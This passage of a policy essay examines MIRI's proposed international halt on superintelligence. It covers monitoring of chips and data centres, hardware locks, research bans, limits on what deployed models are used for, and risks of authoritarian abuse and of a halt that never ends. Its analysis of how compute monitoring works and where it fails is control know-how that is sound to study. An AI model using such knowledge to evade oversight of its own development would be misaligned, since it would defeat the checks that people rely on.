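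Tegmark's institute organised the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause until people know how to keep powerful AI under democratic control. Both give the public a role that the draft agreement, with its two-member Council, does not. But the statement requires public support only for lifting the ban, and does not specify who would enforce the ban in the meantime or how the public could restrain them.

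### Ball and Thiel

Ball argues that researchers cannot learn by speculation whether a technology is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of an ASI and test them under constraint. Under a ban, he says, only a specially approved group could do that. The result would be a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel", holding the technology that the ban was meant to keep from everyone.

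The draft agreement would at first prevent the monopoly that Ball fears, because it would ban the United States and China from building ASI as well. But a monopoly could still emerge when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting restrictions could be a globally monitored development project, and Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific collaboration like CERN. Either project could become that monopoly, so MIRI's plan may only postpone the question of who controls ASI.

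Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies reach values of $50 trillion. He also concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst disasters, since damages of $100 trillion would bankrupt any company and still leave most victims uncompensated. He prefers that governments react to demonstrated harms and build standards from experience. Tegmark replied that this approach worked for cars and fire but fails for a technology where even one mistake is too many. How convincing his reply is depends on how likely extinction is, the question on which he and Ball disagree most.

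Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, made a broader argument in 2025, in lectures on the Antichrist and in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He thinks a world tyrant would rise by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and by offering control as the remedy. The worry makes sense even without the religion, because frightened people may hand over powers that they would never yield to a conqueror, and nobody can escape a government that covers the whole world.

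The draft agreement gives Thiel's argument some support, since it would bind countries that never joined and leave them no safe way to opt out. But tyrants can exploit a real danger, so his argument cannot show that ASI is safe. Fear of nuclear war also led to treaties and inspectors, but not to a world state. Thiel's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for emergency powers, including people who ask sincerely.

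### Less centralised options

One alternative is to develop defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and hardened computer networks, that don't require a world authority. Supporters call this defensive acceleration. Ball favours controls on physical bottlenecks, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. These measures would restrict far fewer people than a treaty on chips and research.

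MIRI's staff doubt that defensive measures would be enough. Biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get powerful AI before the defences are ready. An ASI might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. That is a strong reason not to rely on defence alone against ASI, but only a weak objection to using it against terrorists and criminals.

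Governments could also prepare for a halt without starting one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", so that governments could stop AI development if the evidence of danger grew. It argues that if opponents admit humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, their plan in those scenarios is to die. Like MIRI's off switch, the brakes would need some monitoring from the start.

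The companies could also restrain themselves by agreeing on limits to their systems' capabilities and on the safeguards a lab must show before it passes one. In the debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said labs would probably run a safety test without any law requiring it if enough credible people supported the test.

An agreement among labs would not need an Executive Council or airstrikes. But it would bind only the labs that joined, and any lab that thought it could win the race would have a reason to leave. Even if every lab kept its word, the people who run those companies would still make the decisions about the most powerful AI, and they are the small group that Scher and colleagues fear.

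## Could the controls stay limited, and could they end?

Scher and colleagues also argue that governments could design the controls to be hard to abuse. They suggest that several countries should share control, that each authority's powers should be narrow, and that officials should act openly. In the May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher add equal duties for every country, and monitoring that reveals as little as possible about what people do with their computers. The November draft includes parts of all five safeguards:

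| Safeguard | What the draft agreement provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | The United States and China must agree | Votes for other countries |
| Narrow powers | Research rules cover only work that advances towards ASI or undermines verification | A court to stop officials from widening the rules |
| Transparency | States must publish their reasons for using force | A general duty to tell the public who is under monitoring |
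| Equal duties | The same training limits for everyone | Equal rights to inspect, approve and see information |
| Private monitoring | Methods should be narrow "when possible" | Secure technology for doing it remotely |

Some ways of checking a data centre reveal little about its users. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. If the chips are connected with slow cables, the owner can run existing models but cannot train a large new one, and inspectors need to check only the cables. Chips might also carry tamper-resistant circuits that report what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that circuits able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Their draft therefore relies on inspectors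 and cameras, or on switching the chips off.

They also mention hardware locks that would let a chip keep running only if several countries approved. The locks are meant to make withdrawal harder, but they might also stop a government from using its chips against its own citizens. The locks would also let foreign governments shut down a country's AI services.

Barnett and Scher admit that they have not solved the problem. They write that centralised control of computing "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and ask how governments could avoid this during a long moratorium. They offer three ideas in a few words each: mutual deterrence, procedures that need several parties' consent, and teaching AIs shared values. The question is one of about 400 in the agenda, and they do not mark it as especially important, although they do mark the question of how to monitor chips without invading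 privacy. Six months later, the November paper dealt with safeguards against domestic abuse in a couple of sentences. MIRI has not yet produced a good design, though one may be possible.

### Why monitoring would tend to spread

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability threefold each year. To keep the same level of assurance, officials would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters just as fast. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated faster progress, at about sixfold a year. Work that needs 16 H100s would then fit on a single one after:

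- ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years at the threefold rate
- ln 16 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years at the sixfold rate

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, that makes a given capability 3.9 times cheaper each year. In about 3.4 years, work that needs $500,000 worth of chips today would need $5,000 worth, roughly the price of a powerful home computer. With sixfold algorithmic progress, it would take about 2.2 years.

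The limit includes a safety margin, so a cluster would not become dangerous as soon as it exceeded the limit. But the margin would shrink every year, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If the margin kept shrinking, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

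MIRI wants the research ban partly to protect the privacy of computer owners. The ban would do this by limiting what researchers may study, teach and publish, and it would work only if those limits lasted as long as the halt.

The limits might hold reasonably well. The threefold rate comes from years in which thousands of people worked on better methods and many of them published freely. Barnett and Scher suggest that rogue researchers would progress more slowly, because they would lack computing for experiments and new ideas may get harder to find. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also get more out of an old model by finding a better way to prompt it, which requires no training. Scher and colleagues expect some progress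 to continue despite the ban, so they want officials to keep testing new models and adjusting the limits.

Research in countries outside the agreement would add to the pressure to expand the controls. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that such research could make smaller clusters of chips dangerous, and that if only some countries joined, the agreement would require "ever more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures". But it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. It also wants governments to discourage AI researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and to put those who move abroad to do banned work at risk of arrest.

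The philosopher Nick Bostrom described where this could lead in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if one ball were a technology, such as a homemade nuclear bomb, that let any small group devastate civilisation. He argues that to survive such an invention, the world might need both effective global governance and policing that could stop almost anyone before they acted. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and acknowledges that a despot could misuse such a system.

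In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls such inventions "recipes for ruin" and expects ASI to speed up their discovery. He thinks the only protection against some of them may be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them.

MIRI can use this argument to justify acting early, while dangerous AI still needs a data centre. But if the research ban failed, the same argument would support watching everyone, and an international body with inspectors and lists of researchers would already exist.

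### Existing models can now help with AI research

Scher and colleagues thought people could safely keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to help create ASI. They warned that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would take "more invasive measures".

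Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggests that this has begun to happen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

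In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Anthropic's risk report from August is a better guide to how much AI speeds up research than the fact that AI leads a quarter of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company found its research significantly faster with AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. That is well short of full automation, but it is enough to undermine the assumption of 2025. If a halt began now, the models still in use would already be speeding up the research it was meant to stop.

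Slow cables would not help, because they let chips run models freely. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do. AI companies already scan requests for signs of attempts to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues do not know how reliable such checks are. They warn that verifying what models are used for could become impossible as capabilities grow. Officials or their software might also have to examine the work of many ordinary programmers, because a request to make a program run faster can look much like a request to improve a training method.

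Governments could instead withdraw the most capable models or, as Barnett and Scher mention, require companies to train them to refuse to help with AI research. Either would be less intrusive than reading everyone's requests. Companies could apply such rules to models that run only in their own data centres, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

Supporters of a halt can reasonably answer that all this is a reason to stop sooner. Scher and colleagues claimed only that their plan would be enough if governments adopted it when they wrote it, and they warned that further advances could weaken it. By their reasoning, a treaty would now have to be more intrusive than the one they defended to be enough.

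### Who would decide that the halt could end?

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after:

- alignment researchers had built up a record, over years, of solving problems in their field;
- experts agreed that their methods would work on an ASI;
- strong controls existed against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project was ready to develop AI cautiously.

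World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before ending the halt. Barnett and Scher write that the halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

The draft names no one to certify that these conditions have been met. The decision would fall to the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to change them. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but it would also protect rules that were no longer needed. Researchers already disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so a government that benefited from the controls could always find an expert who was not yet convinced that the conditions had been met.

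Many emergency laws deal with this problem by expiring unless legislators renew them. MIRI could hardly accept an expiry date for the whole halt, because it would be fatal if the halt expired while ASI was still uncontrollable. But governments could put expiry dates on particular powers, such as interviewing researchers or tracking their jobs, without letting anyone build ASI. An outside scientific panel could also publish its own verdict on the conditions, even if the Council kept the final decision.

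Two essays from 2023 explain why a pause might never end well. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's agenda) warned that campaigners could get a much longer pause than they wanted. He argued that as computing became cheaper, maintaining the pause would take ever stricter worldwide enforcement, and perhaps something close to a world government. The arithmetic above supports his argument unless the research ban works.

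Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, so a pause would slow their work on making AI safe. If she is right, a pause would make the conditions for ending it harder to meet. She also expected chips and ideas to accumulate during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended.

MIRI's draft partly addresses this, because its limits on chip production and research would reduce the jump and officials could exempt safety tests from the training limits. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, which nobody fully understands. But they could not build more capable ones to check whether their methods still worked, and the exit conditions depend on confidence about systems far more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk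 substantially. They prefer an agreement that could last decades because leaders could always end it early, but this assumes that leaders would want to end it.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have tended to loosen when new leaders took over and when people could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and new technology might remove the pressure that comes from changes of leader. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

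A treaty between rival states would leave the United States and China with their own armies, laws and economies, so it would not be a world government. People could still compare life in the two countries. But if every country had to obey the AI ban, nobody could compare countries with and without it, so no country could show whether the ban was still necessary.

A halt could lead to tyranny even if it ended on time. Governments would run the halt, so they would set the terms for the next AI project. If that project solved alignment, whoever controlled it could decide the ASI's purpose, and a ruler with an army could seize the project. China's government, one of the two that would have to approve the project, is already authoritarian.

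Barnett and Scher ask what multilateral controls would make such a project "properly democratic", but leave the answer to future research. Without a halt, a government could also seize a private company's ASI. The halt would give people more time to prevent this, but it would also leave the project without rivals. Supporters of the halt would therefore need to settle who controls the project before they put all the work in one place.

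### Nuclear inspectors and the war with Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities without governing the countries that host them. Scher and colleagues report that it uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. American regulators station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Continuously monitoring a few thousand large data centres would not be very different.

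Controls on research would be harder to keep limited. Few people handle uranium at work, but Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve a hospital. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that, for this reason, AI may need more monitoring than earlier dangerous technologies.

Secrecy rules have sometimes shrunk without disappearing. The American government used arms-export rules to hold back private encryption until 1996, then relaxed them. It also loosened its nuclear secrecy law in 1954 to make room for a civilian industry, but the law's central rule still applies, eighty years after Congress passed it.

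The record of enforcement is less encouraging. Heavy sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq, which followed the country's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. They do not mention that in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and overthrew its government.

Iran is the most recent example. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site cites the limited strike of June 2025 under the heading "This method has worked before". Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence,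 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The war makes the June strike a poor model of limited force. If the war was about the nuclear programme, the strike had not settled the matter. If it had wider aims, the attempt to stop a dangerous technology became mixed up with them, which the draft agreement says must not happen. The school in Minab also shows how much depends on good evidence, and an outsider would find it harder to tell what a data centre is doing than to recognise a school.

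Yudkowsky and Soares accept that force might not stay limited. They write on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site that saving humanity would justify even war, if the country breaking the ban chose to escalate. In 2026, it was the United States and Israel that escalated, and the United States would hold one of the two seats on the Council that judges whether force was proportionate.
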